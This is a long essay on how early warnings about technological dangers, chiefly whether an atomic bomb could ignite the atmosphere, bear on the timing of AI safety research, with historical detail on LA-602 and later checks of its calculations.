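# Early Work on Technological Risks and What It Suggests for the Timing of AI Safety Work

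## The question: when is it too early to work on a risk?

Scientists have several times studied a technological danger before anyone had seen it do harm. During the Second World War, physicists building the atomic bomb for the Manhattan Project asked whether it could set fire to the atmosphere. In the 1970s, chemists worked out how aircraft exhaust and spray-can gases might destroy the ozone layer, and biologists halted some of their experiments for fear of making new pathogens. In the 1980s, people began to worry about "grey goo", a swarm of tiny machines that copy themselves without limit. In each case people had some theory but very few observations, and enough time has passed to compare their worries with what happened.

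Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, now face the same kind of decision. Someone who starts work decades before a danger arrives may pick the wrong danger, the wrong part of the right one, or a remedy that nobody ends up needing. But waiting for a clearer view may leave too little time to build the remedy.

### Nearsightedness

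In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considers when to work on existential risks, which are dangers of human extinction or other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The trouble with starting early, he writes, is that people are "nearsighted with respect to time". The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and where to start reducing it.

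Ord gives the example of a researcher who decides that AI is the largest existential risk and spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She might later learn that AI was not the most critical risk, or that it was but her part of it was not the critical part. She might also learn that mainstream AI researchers were about to solve her problem anyway, or that work on policy, such as the regulation of AI research, would have been more valuable than work on the technology. Ord adds that later researchers could perhaps have done the same work with less effort, using tools that did not exist when she began.

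Some of these losses can happen even when an early researcher is right about both the danger and the remedy. If mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway, she added little, so being correct doesn't show that her work was useful. Ord criticizes her for putting herself "unnecessarily at the mercy of bad luck" when she could have waited until she knew more, not for failing to foresee the future.

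Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) gives a more recent example of how quickly a technology can change. Nine years before it was written, there were no large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, and no transformers, the network design on which those models run. A safety technique fitted closely to the AI of early 2017 was therefore fitted to a different kind of system. One reader who replied on the Effective Altruism Forum disagrees with Ord about priorities and wants most people to prepare for powerful AI arriving soon, but argues partly from the same observation, that a near future is easier to aim at because less will have changed.

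Some questions about a future risk are probably much harder to answer early than others. Whether a given nuclear reaction can sustain itself in air depends on physics, so the answer is the same in every decade. But how a machine that nobody has designed yet will fail depends partly on choices people have still to make. Ord treats nearsightedness as a general tendency and doesn't make this distinction in his essay, but it matters a good deal for deciding which work can sensibly start early.

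Ord concludes that an hour of work on a risk is worth more the later it comes, but only "other things being equal". He immediately adds that they are not equal, partly because some research requires a long series of steps that must be done in sequence.

### Direct work and general-purpose work

Nearsightedness is a bigger problem for direct work than for general-purpose work. Direct work addresses a specific danger or remedy, and it loses most of its use if that danger turns out not to matter. General-purpose work stays useful whichever danger proves real. Ord's examples of general-purpose resources are political influence, advocates for the cause, money and earning potential, all of which people can redirect when they learn more. Basic measurements, trained people and working institutions are also general-purpose resources.

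For a town under a volcano, a wall that steers lava down the western valley is direct work. It does nothing if the lava comes down the eastern side or if the main danger is ash. Seismometers, a staff geologist and a good road out of town will help in almost any eruption, and the road will also help in a flood.

The line is less clear in practice than this suggests. The geologist who maps old lava flows to site the wall will also learn how often the volcano erupts, which is useful even if the town never builds the wall. A reader who replied to the Global Priorities Project essay, a copy of Ord's 2014 text on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that concrete research teaches things that abstract theorising does not, and that it attracts people who want to do research, whereas talk about research attracts people who like to talk. The same reader noted that somebody eventually has to do the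 work. A town with savings and advocates is still not safe without an evacuation plan. Ord partly agrees, since he allows that some specialist research has to come early to establish whether a risk is credible.

A practical way to sort work on a risk is to ask how useful it would still be if the risk disappeared. The wall would be almost useless, but the map of old lava flows would still be quite useful, even though the geologist drew it for the wall.

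### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy at the University of Aston, approached the problem through regulation. His book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes what is now called the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology is easiest to steer when people know least about it. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them and still be able to change it. Early on they can change it but don't know what to change, and by the time they know, change has become slow and expensive.

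Collingridge used the car as his example. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the dependence on a fuel that runs out. By the time he wrote, these effects were obvious but hard to do much about. He attributed the difficulty to entrenchment, in which technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many.

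Ord and Collingridge both start from the fact that little is known early on. Ord treats this as a reason to put off direct work, while Collingridge adds that delay has its own disadvantage, which grows as understanding improves.

Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve this. He held that people who make decisions about a new technology act under ignorance, meaning they cannot list all the possible outcomes, let alone give each a probability. He advised them to prefer decisions where they can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. According to Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, this meant in practice that a society should keep several technical options open, choose options with low fixed costs when it cannot tell what a mistake would cost to fix, and favour many small units over a few very large ones.

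Croy has a good objection. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and deciding how much to spend on it requires the kind of forecast that Collingridge rules out. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have put a price on monitoring it. That some mistakes will happen doesn't show that they will be bad enough to justify the expense. Croy thinks that under complete ignorance one might as well choose at random, but he doubts that such ignorance is common. People can predict the consequences of many, if not most, technologies to some degree, and how well they can do so has to be determined case by case. The four historical dangers were all partly predictable in this way, because although nobody had seen the harm, people could reason about it from physics, chemistry or biology.

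Another limit to Collingridge's advice is that somebody has to survive a mistake to correct it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind recommend a strategy of "observe and mitigate" for most risks, in which a technology is released in stages and rules are tightened where problems appear. They think that premature rules often backfire, and they cite the deregulation of American airlines, which brought economic benefits without making flying less safe. They reject this strategy for harms large enough to damage humanity as a whole, because the first harm observed would already be the catastrophe. Their example is the ignition of the atmosphere, which physicists had to rule out by theory. They accept that research on future problems may produce remedies that later prove infeasible, disproportionate or unnecessary.

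*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that governments commissioned, describes much the same problem as an "evidence dilemma". It adds that a government that moves too soon can entrench a measure that doesn't work, a risk that Ord's researcher does not face. A decade of research on the wrong problem mostly goes unused, whereas a bad law stays in force until someone repeals it. Early research and early regulation therefore need separate judgements, even when the same warning prompted both.

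Genus and Stirling find a reason in Collingridge's own work to look to old cases for help with a new technology. The knowledge that lets people avoid big mistakes may be about a class of similar decisions, and people can have that knowledge before they know much about the new technology itself. The four cases here are a small class, and they are probably unusual because they are famous.

### Five tests for an early warning

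An early warning can be right in one respect and wrong in another, so a single verdict on whether it was right loses most of the information. We use five questions to assess each respect separately.

1. Was the hazard real? This is a question about the world, and the answer may draw on everything that people have learned since. If later evidence shows that the hazard was absent or negligible, the warning was a false alarm.
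2. Was the mechanism right? The town may be right to fear its volcano and wrong to fear lava, if ash is what kills people. Early work is misdirected when it aims at a hazard, mechanism or remedy that turns out not to be the one that mattered.
3. Was there useful lead time? Lead time runs from the first serious analysis of a danger to the moment the danger arrives or would have arrived. It can be too short for anyone to finish a remedy. It can also be so long that nobody can yet tell what the remedy should be.
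4. Did the work change what people did? Governments and companies may ignore a correct analysis, or may already have been about to do what it recommends.
5. Was the concern reasonable on the evidence then available?

Early work counts as vindicated when the hazard proved real and the analysis helped people to deal with it.

Even whether a hazard was real can be hard to determine, because a successful precaution prevents the harm that would have been evidence of it. If no harm occurred, either there was no hazard or somebody prevented the harm. Telling these apart requires a measurement, a better theory, or a comparison with a place where nobody took the precaution.

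People also easily confuse whether a hazard was real with whether it was reasonable to fear it. Suppose geologists give the town's volcano a 5% chance of erupting in the next ten years. An eruption would do $1 billion of damage, and $10 million of protective works would prevent all of it. The expected loss is 5% of $1 billion, or $50 million, which is five times the price of the works, so the town should build them. There is a 95% chance that the volcano then stays quiet and the money looks wasted. But if a hundred such towns built the works, they would spend $1 billion in total, about five of the volcanoes would erupt, and the works would prevent about $5 billion of damage. The 95 or so towns that had no eruption would still have been right to build them. A precaution is worth taking when it costs less than the probability of the harm times its size, whether or not the harm later occurs.

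A quiet decade is also weak evidence against the geologists. If a sceptic had put the chance at 0.1%, the sceptic would have given quiet a probability of 0.999, compared with the geologists' 0.95, so the quiet favours the sceptic by a factor of only about 1.05. Someone who began undecided between the two should end up about 51% confident in the sceptic's estimate. It would take about 46 quiet volcanoes in a row, each with the same two forecasts, to bring the odds to ten to one in the sceptic's favour. Even if four independent warnings each correctly put the risk at 5%, there is about an 81% chance that none of the four events will happen. The number of false alarms in a handful of cases is therefore very weak evidence of how well the people who raised them had judged.

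Ord illustrates the opposite mistake, made before the event, with an imaginary mayor who hears that the volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider no eruption credible. He also says that when a forecaster names a year, most people think they can start complaining that year that nothing has happened. He expects some of this in 2027 because many media outlets reported the scenario *AI 2027* as a precise prediction, although it was meant as an illustration.

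Anyone whose warning does not come true can later claim to have meant that the danger was only 5% likely. So whether a warning was reasonable has to be judged by what people wrote at the time, what they based their estimate on, and whether they changed their minds when better evidence came in. A precaution can also be excessive even when the concern behind it is reasonable. In the example, a 5% danger justifies spending $10 million but not $100 million.

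Sometimes the 5% reflects only ignorance about a fact that is already fixed, such as whether a bomb can ignite the air. It may then be worth paying to find out before paying for protection. If a $1 million survey could settle whether the volcano will erupt, only the five towns in a hundred that need the works would build them, and the average bill per town, including the survey, would fall from $10 million to $1.5 million. Real surveys are never that conclusive, but the example shows why an early investigation can be good value even if it finds that there was nothing to fear.

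### The four cases

The dates below mark the period of the early work.

| Case | Early work | What people feared |
|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition | 1942–1946 | The heat of an atomic bomb would start a nuclear reaction in the air that spread around the planet. |
| Ozone loss | 1970–1974 | Exhaust from supersonic aircraft, and then chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, gases in spray cans and refrigerators), would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. |
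| Recombinant DNA | 1971–1976 | Microbes carrying genes from other organisms would escape from a laboratory and cause new diseases. |
| Grey goo | from 1986 | Self-replicating machines of molecular size would get out of control and consume the living world. |

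## 1942–1946: could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theoretical physicists at the University of California, Berkeley, to work out how to make an atomic bomb. The bomb would use fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium. Edward Teller, one of the group, was more interested in fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy, as they do in the sun. He hoped that a fission bomb could make deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, hot enough to fuse, allowing a far more powerful weapon that he called the "Super".

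Air also consists of fairly light nuclei, mostly nitrogen. If a fission bomb could make deuterium fuse, perhaps it could do the same to nitrogen. The energy from those reactions might then heat the next layer of air until it fused too, and so on around the planet. "Ignition" here means a self-sustaining nuclear reaction, not ordinary burning.

### The wartime discussion

*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that Teller raised the possibility at the Berkeley meeting. Hans Bethe, who had recently worked out how stars produce their energy and later headed the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance of a chain reaction in air was very low. Forty years later he told an interviewer, "I didn't believe it from the first minute". According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he had found unjustified assumptions in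 Teller's calculation.

Oppenheimer took the possibility more seriously. He went by train to discuss it with Arthur Compton at Compton's holiday home on a lake in Michigan. Compton ran the project's laboratory in Chicago and was a leading expert on how light scatters from electrons. He wrote in his memoir that they decided more experiments were needed to confirm that the air would not ignite. Bethe said that in Oppenheimer's place he would not have bothered to go.

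In an interview for Web of Stories, Teller recalled that Compton treated the worry as one of the main arguments for giving the bomb designers a separate laboratory. All of these accounts were given long afterwards by people with reputations at stake, so it is hard to tell how frightened anyone was in 1942. But in all of them, the physicists brought the question to the people in charge about three years before there was a bomb to test.

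At Los Alamos, Teller worked on the problem with Emil Konopinski. Konopinski had also attended the Berkeley meetings, where he suggested adding tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, to the fuel of the Super. *A lost detail in D–T fusion history* (Paris and Chadwick, 2023) quotes him as saying that he knew from pre-war work how readily tritium and deuterium react. The people who checked whether air could fuse were thus among the few who knew much about fusion. Teller recalled that he had at most about six people for this and several other jobs.

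Their written record from before the first test is less certain. Konopinski and Teller apparently produced a report on ignition in 1943, but historians know of it only through references to it. In a 1991 interview published in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said that he and others had considered Teller's worry and dismissed it. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, which draws on the same interview, describes ignition as "incredibly impossible".

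A letter Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 is closer to the events. Defending the Super, Teller said there was not the remotest possibility of its igniting the atmosphere. But he added that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists' conclusions had then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. He had a motive for saying this, since admitting some past doubt made his present confidence seem more justified. Still, the letter suggests that in July 1945 the physicists had a convincing argument with some gaps in it.

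The first test, code-named Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Fermi had jokingly taken bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world or only New Mexico. James Conant, one of the officials in charge of the wartime project, found the flash so much longer and brighter than he expected that he thought for a moment the atmosphere had caught fire. He had heard people joking about that possibility a few minutes earlier.

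### The famous report came after the test

*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, usually known by its Los Alamos number, LA-602, is a report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test. It therefore cannot be the calculation that cleared the way for the test, though popular accounts often describe it that way. Its reasoning probably resembles what Konopinski and Teller had done during the war, but nobody can check how closely without the 1943 report.

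By 1946 there was a new reason to write the argument out. The US Navy planned to explode atomic bombs at sea that summer, one of them under water, and people had begun to ask publicly whether the ocean might explode. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who had spent his career studying high pressures, wrote to Bethe about it in March. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but it bothered him that any argument for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked weak to an outsider. He also feared a public reaction against all of science if the safety case turned out to be flimsy. His letter reached General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, and may have prompted LA-602, though no document shows that it did.

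In the same month, Bethe (1946) answered the question publicly in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He called the concern "very well taken" and said it needed detailed examination, a much more respectful response than his later remarks.

LA-602 stayed secret for decades, so outsiders could not check the main calculation. Nautilus gives 1973 as the year of the report's release, and Wiescher and Langanke give 1979.

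### Why nitrogen was the reaction to fear

A nuclear reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated layer gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. Otherwise, the layer cools and the reaction dies out. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore compared the two rates.

They first considered nitrogen as the fuel. It makes up about 78% of the air, and its nuclei are less tightly bound than those of oxygen or the rare gases, so rearranging them can release more energy. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, the most favourable common result is a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a fast helium nucleus). This reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), millions of times more than ordinary burning, which releases roughly one electronvolt per atom.

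Two nitrogen nuclei can also merge into a silicon nucleus and give off a gamma ray. This reaction releases more energy in total, but it is rare, and the gamma ray would carry its energy out of the hot region. Other outcomes release less than 17.7 MeV. The three physicists assumed that every fusion released the full 17.7 MeV, which overstated the danger.

They also considered hydrogen, because a hydrogen nucleus can react with nitrogen. Dry air contains little hydrogen, but a bomb over the ocean could throw up clouds of steam. One of the possible reactions needs nitrogen-15, which makes up less than half a percent of natural nitrogen. For the others, they could draw on experiments in which physicists had fired neutrons and alpha particles at nitrogen. Reactions in those experiments were quite infrequent, and there was no reason to expect hydrogen nuclei to react much more often. The same measurements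 showed that the particles released by one nitrogen fusion would add little by striking more nitrogen.

### How much energy fusion could supply

How often two nuclei react depends on their cross section, which is the target area that one presents to the other. Physicists measure it in barns (1 barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). In 1946 nobody had measured the cross section for a reaction between two nitrogen nuclei.

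The three physicists instead used the geometric size of the nuclei, which gave about 2 barns. This assumes that any two nitrogen nuclei that touch will fuse. In reality, many pairs would bounce off each other or exchange a few particles. Slow pairs would rarely touch, because both nuclei are positively charged and repel each other. Slow nuclei can sometimes get through this repulsion by quantum tunnelling, and the physicist George Gamow had worked out how often this happens. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did the calculation twice, once with Gamow's correction for slow nuclei and once with 2 barns at every energy.

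The energy gained per nitrogen nucleus per second is then

½ × N × σ × v × Q

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, σ is the cross section, v is the average speed at which two nuclei approach each other and Q is the energy per reaction. The factor of ½ is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei and should be counted only once.

Suppose the air is at a temperature of 10 MeV. Physicists often state very high temperatures as energies, and this one is about 116 billion kelvin, more than 7,000 times as hot as the centre of the sun. N is about 4 × 10¹⁹, σ is 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, and v is about 1.9 × 10⁹ centimetres per second, or 6% of the speed of light. Their product is about 150,000, so each nucleus would fuse after roughly seven millionths of a second. Multiplying 150,000 by 17.7 MeV and halving the result gives about 1.3 million MeV per nucleus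 per second.

Wiescher and Langanke write that before the test nobody could call ignition impossible, because the cross section had not been measured. The lack of measurements would be a serious problem for a best estimate, but it matters much less here because the physicists needed only to know that the cross section was no larger than 2 barns, which they could infer from the size of the nucleus. The LessWrong post *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier* notes that a 1976 measurement indicates that the true value probably never exceeds 1 barn.

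### How much energy the air would lose

At these temperatures, atoms separate into nuclei and free electrons. When an electron passes near a nucleus, it changes direction and emits an X-ray. Physicists call this radiation bremsstrahlung, German for "braking radiation". Air is transparent enough for most of this radiation to escape, which removes energy from the reaction.

The nuclei and the electrons are not equally hot, which complicates the calculation. An alpha particle shares its energy most easily with particles of similar weight, so it mainly heats other nuclei. The nuclei then pass some of this heat to the much lighter electrons, which radiate it away. The three physicists handled this in four steps.

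1. They chose a temperature for the nuclei.
2. They found the electron temperature at which electrons radiate energy as fast as they receive it from the nuclei.
3. They calculated the bremsstrahlung at that electron temperature.
4. They divided this loss by the energy gained from fusion at the chosen nuclear temperature.

They called the result of the last step the "safety factor". If it is above 1, the air loses energy faster than it gains it and the reaction stops, but if it is below 1, the reaction could in principle spread.

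At fairly low temperatures the safety factor is in the thousands, because hardly any nuclei can overcome their repulsion and fusion supplies almost no energy. It then falls steeply as the temperature rises, since extra heat increases fusion much more than it increases radiation. Once most collisions are energetic enough to overcome the repulsion, further heating only makes the nuclei meet somewhat more often, and the safety factor levels off. Its lowest value is about 1.6, at a nuclear temperature near 10 MeV, where the loss is about 2.1 million MeV per nucleus per second and the fusion gain worked out above is 1.3 million.

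A safety factor of 1.6 is a small margin when the risk is the end of the world, and the abstract of LA-602 describes the fall in the safety factor as the only disquieting feature of the result. But 1.6 was not meant as a best estimate. If the true cross section is at most 1 barn, fusion supplies at most half as much energy as in the calculation that gave 1.6, and the factor is at least 3.2.

The reaction would not sustain itself even in a fireball big enough to trap its own radiation. The Trinity fireball was in fact opaque for a short time. The physicists reasoned that X-rays that cannot escape fill the hot region, and that filling a space with radiation at such temperatures takes an enormous amount of energy. By a simple estimate, if every nitrogen nucleus in the region fused and none of the energy got out, the region would settle at a temperature below 20 million kelvin, far too cool for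 nitrogen to go on fusing.

### How much air a bomb would have to heat

The argument so far assumes that some body of air has already reached 10 MeV. A bomb would have to heat a large enough pocket of air to that temperature. If the pocket is too small, the alpha particles escape into cold air before they have shared their energy, and the pocket cools.

The three physicists put the alpha particle's mean free path, the average distance it travels between collisions, at 57 metres. The hot region therefore had to be a sphere of at least that radius. We can work out roughly what it would take to heat it:

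- A sphere with a radius of 57 metres has a volume of about 776,000 cubic metres and contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei.
- At a temperature of 10 MeV, each nucleus has an average energy of 15 MeV.
- The nuclei alone therefore need about 6 × 10³² MeV, or 10²⁰ joules. This is equal to about 23,000 megatons of TNT.

The Trinity bomb released about 20 kilotons. Heating the sphere would take the energy of more than a million such bombs, even if all of it went into the air in the right form. Producing that energy would require the complete fission of well over a thousand tonnes of plutonium, compared with the roughly six kilograms in Trinity's core. Most of a fission bomb's energy also comes out in forms that cannot heat the nuclei this way. If only 1% is usable, it would take more than 100 million bombs, which agrees with the shortfall of eight orders of magnitude given in *Nuclear physics of Alex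 Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*.

The case is less reassuring if two nitrogen nuclei turn into carbon and oxygen instead. These products carry more electric charge and stop sooner, so a sphere with a radius of only 7 metres might be enough. Heating that sphere to the same temperature would take about 40 megatons, or some 2,000 Trinity bombs, and a hundred times more at 1% efficiency. No bomb of 1945 came anywhere near 40 megatons, but that is a plausible yield for a hydrogen bomb. The protection is that this reaction releases less energy than the one that makes magnesium, so its safety factor is higher.

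Expansion would make ignition harder still. A ball of air at 10 MeV would expand at roughly 10,000 kilometres per second, so the larger sphere would lose much of its heat in several millionths of a second. That is about as long as a nitrogen nucleus would take to fuse, even with a cross section of 2 barns.

### What Compton scattering adds

The shortage of energy rules out igniting the atmosphere only for bombs of limited size, and Teller wanted to build much larger ones. The Super was also worrying because it would burn deuterium. Deuterium nuclei have a small charge, so burning them loses less energy as radiation than a fission bomb does. An argument that relied on bombs having too little energy would have had to be redone for each new design.

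Konopinski, Marvin and Teller found a further energy loss that grows with the size of the hot region. An X-ray usually escapes a small pocket of hot air without hitting anything. In a larger region it is likely to hit an electron, since an X-ray in air of normal density travels some tens of metres or more between such collisions. The electrons are so hot that the X-ray usually gains energy from them, in a form of Compton scattering. The electrons then take more energy from the nuclei.

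Depending on the temperature, this loss can increase the safety factor by up to 340%. If the full increase applied where the factor was lowest, it would rise from 1.6 to about 7. The loss is greatest where the danger would otherwise be greatest, because a bomb has to heat a large volume to start the reaction, and a large volume makes X-rays collide with electrons. Even if the reaction did start, the same loss would affect it once it had spread a distance that is short compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

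The abstract, which Inside Science prints in full, says that Compton scattering "will make a chain reaction in air impossible" even with bombs of more than 1,000 cubic metres, roughly a cube ten metres on a side. Wiescher and Langanke nevertheless read the abstract as a warning that more powerful bombs might still ignite the air. They quote the preceding sentence, which says that only much larger bombs could reach the necessary temperatures.

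### A worst-case calculation

LA-602 is a worst-case calculation. Because the physicists understood some of the processes poorly, they adopted an open policy of exaggerating the danger wherever a point looked doubtful, so that a safe result would hold with a margin.

| Uncertain point | What the physicists assumed | Why this exaggerates the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per fusion | 17.7 MeV every time | Most other common outcomes release less. |
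| Chance of fusion | Every pair of nuclei that touch will fuse (2 barns) | Many pairs would bounce off or only exchange particles. |
| Where the energy goes | All of it first heats the nuclei | Some goes directly to electrons, which radiate it away. |
| Where the energy ends up | It stays where the reaction released it | Fast particles carry some of it into colder air. |

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" also left out several effects that would have reduced the energy a bomb could deliver to the air, because their size was uncertain.

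This method suits a question in which one answer is acceptable and the other is not. The physicists needed to know only whether nitrogen could fuse fast enough to ignite the atmosphere, not how fast it actually fuses. An upper limit on the rate could answer that as well as a measurement, so a short geometric calculation could replace years of experiments.

But a worst-case calculation is informative only if it comes out safe, so the physicists were partly lucky to get such a clear answer. If nitrogen nuclei had been larger and the upper limit on the cross section had been 4 barns, the gain from fusion would have doubled, the loss would have stayed the same and the safety factor would have fallen to 0.8. The physicists could then no longer have ruled out ignition from the radiation losses alone. Nor would they have shown that bombs could ignite the air, since the true cross section might still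 have been a quarter of the limit. They would have had to rely on the bomb's lack of energy and on Compton scattering, or wait for measurements.

A worst-case calculation also covers only the mechanisms someone has thought of, however pessimistic its assumptions are. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed that the reaction would spread as a simple flat front, but they acknowledged a "distant possibility" that some more complicated way of burning could sustain itself. They also pointed out that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through the shock to the ground and the radioactive contamination of the air. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

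This caution seems to conflict with the word "impossible" in the abstract, but the two are consistent if "impossible" refers to the mechanism analysed and the caution refers to anything the analysis missed. It is still a strange way to end a safety report written a year after the test. Later physicists did re-examine the problem, and a disputed figure of three chances in a million became associated with it.

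### Why the question could be answered early

The nearsightedness Ord describes hardly applied to this danger, because Teller had named a specific reaction between specific nuclei. The bomb's design mattered only because it determined how much energy the bomb released and in what form, and the physicists could estimate both roughly before anybody had built one.

Most of the theory was also ready. In 1938 Gamow and Teller had published a method for calculating fusion rates in stars, and the atmospheric calculation applied it to air. Physicists already understood how electrons radiate and how X-rays scatter. They lacked only the nitrogen cross section, and they could put an upper limit on it without an experiment. If Teller had asked his question in 1925, before anyone knew about quantum tunnelling or the neutron, nobody could have given a good answer.

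Waiting would have brought better data. In the early 1950s the laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, built an accelerator to measure reactions like this one. But the harm could have happened as early as the first bomb test, so an answer in the 1950s would have come several years too late. The physicists had about three years before the test, which was enough time for the crude calculation.

The work also took little effort. A handful of people did it alongside other jobs, using much the same knowledge of fusion that Teller needed for the Super. Like the survey of the volcano, it was worth doing even if there was nothing to fear, as Bethe thought from the start.

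## After 1946: how far the ignition calculation could be trusted

LA-602 ended with a request for further work, and physicists returned to the question several times over the next three decades. Bethe had already published one check in March 1946, five months before the date on LA-602. He was responding to public fears about the Navy's tests, and his argument was quite different from the one in LA-602.

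Bethe considered how hot a bomb could make the surrounding air or water, rather than what air would do at 116 billion kelvin. A bomb's firing mechanism, neutron reflector and other parts weigh many times more than its nuclear explosive, and they absorb heat. He therefore put the temperature of the surrounding air or water at about one million degrees, compared with 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Even in a star, hydrogen fuses so slowly that it lasts for billions of years. The sun stays hot because its heat can hardly escape, whereas a small pocket of hot water in a cold sea would lose its heat almost at once. Bethe calculated that at 20 million degrees the most likely reactions would produce heat at least 10²⁶ times too slowly to replace what was lost.

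Bridgman had worried about going far beyond known conditions. Bethe thought the bomb tests did not do this, because the nuclei involved move more slowly than those physicists already studied in laboratories, and the theory had always held at low energies. The main danger he saw was a resonance, an energy at which two nuclei react unusually readily. He allowed for the strongest possible resonance and still found an enormous safety margin. But he wrote that any improved bomb would need its own detailed check before a test.

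Teller asked for such a check in 1951, before the first test of a hydrogen bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein describes it in a comment printed in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan 2023). The physicist Gregory Breit and his group reworked the problem from first principles, using what people had learned about fusion since 1946. They found some better ways to set it up and reached essentially the same conclusion.

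### Dudley's article and the Livermore calculations

In November 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics in Illinois, revived the fear in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. His article, "The Ultimate Catastrophe", described a chain reaction that would consume the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the oceans. He wanted somebody to repeat the calculations on a modern computer. Bethe replied in the same journal that there was no chance of such a reaction.

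The Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designed nuclear weapons, did run the computer calculations. Its director reported the results to a government official in December, in a letter published as Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*. (The letter's references date the release of LA-602 to February 1973, so the later date of 1979 is probably wrong.)

By then physicists had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react at energies near the point where they overcome their repulsion. At lower energies the rate fell off as Gamow's theory predicts. The Livermore group nevertheless assumed that nitrogen had a cross section five times its geometric size at high energies, and held it at 1 barn down to energies where the repulsion should make fusion almost impossible. They then calculated the effect of a 375-megaton bomb in this unrealistically reactive air. In the calculation,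 the reactions soon stopped, after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy.

For the ocean, they modeled a 500-megaton bomb in water with more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium. Fusion added 0.006%. They wrote that the reaction failed to spread even through a sea of pure heavy water, in which deuterium replaces all the ordinary hydrogen.

These results were reassuring, but they covered only particular bombs. Showing that a 500-megaton bomb wouldn't ignite a model sea doesn't rule out ignition by a larger one. In 1979 two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published a more general treatment, *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, which examined what it would take for a nuclear detonation to travel any distance through an atmosphere or an ocean.

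In 1979, Weaver and Wood found that the sea would need about twenty times its actual deuterium to sustain a detonation, or one atom for every 300 of hydrogen instead of one for every 6,000 or so. Even then, starting the reaction would take a bomb of about 20 million megatons, some 400,000 times as powerful as the largest ever exploded, a Soviet bomb of about 50 megatons tested in 1961. The required bomb would also be 40,000 times as powerful as the one in the 1975 calculation, which is probably why the 1979 calculation showed ignition in a sea with less deuterium than the 1975 calculation had assumed. Weaver and Wood concluded that the Earth's real atmosphere and oceans could not sustain a detonation under any circumstances.

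A result in this form is more useful than another "no" because it gives how far actual conditions are from dangerous ones, and a sceptic can ask whether any plausible mistake is that large. The amount of deuterium in seawater is also easy to measure and does not depend on bomb design.

### Where "three in a million" came from

Dudley's article also repeated a claim still often made about the Trinity test, that the physicists went ahead knowing there was a chance of about three in a million of destroying the world. The claim comes from an interview that Arthur Compton gave to the novelist Pearl Buck for *American Weekly* in 1959, fourteen years after the test. In Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been higher than three in a million. Calculations then put it at "slightly less", according to the passage reprinted by Inside Science, and the work continued.

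No known document from the 1940s calculates the odds of ignition, and it is hard to see how the physicists could have calculated them. To convert a safety factor of 1.6 on deliberately pessimistic assumptions into odds, someone would have had to estimate how likely each assumption was to be wrong, and LA-602 does not do that. Perhaps Compton was telling Buck roughly how small a risk he would have tolerated.

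In his reply to Dudley, reported by Scientific American, Bethe wrote that Buck, who had interviewed Compton, had completely misunderstood him. In the 1991 interview that Horgan transcribes, Bethe said instead that Compton had never seen his calculations or Konopinski's better ones, and that the question was still "spooking" Compton in 1959. Bethe blamed different people in the two accounts, but in both he held that the figure did not come from the people who had done the physics.

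Wellerstein is more cautious, and suspects that by 1991 Bethe was sick of the subject and played down both the effort and the lingering concern of 1945. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, argues in his book *The Doomsday Machine* that the physicists were more worried than they later admitted. Wellerstein doesn't accept all of this argument, but he thinks Ellsberg shows that the idea was harder to dismiss at the time than Bethe later claimed.

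The number has also changed in the retelling. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is a ninth of three in a million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a paper on AI that calls the story apocryphal, gives three in 100,000, which is ten times three in a million. People are not using the figure to make decisions if it can vary this much without anyone noticing.

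### Castle Bravo

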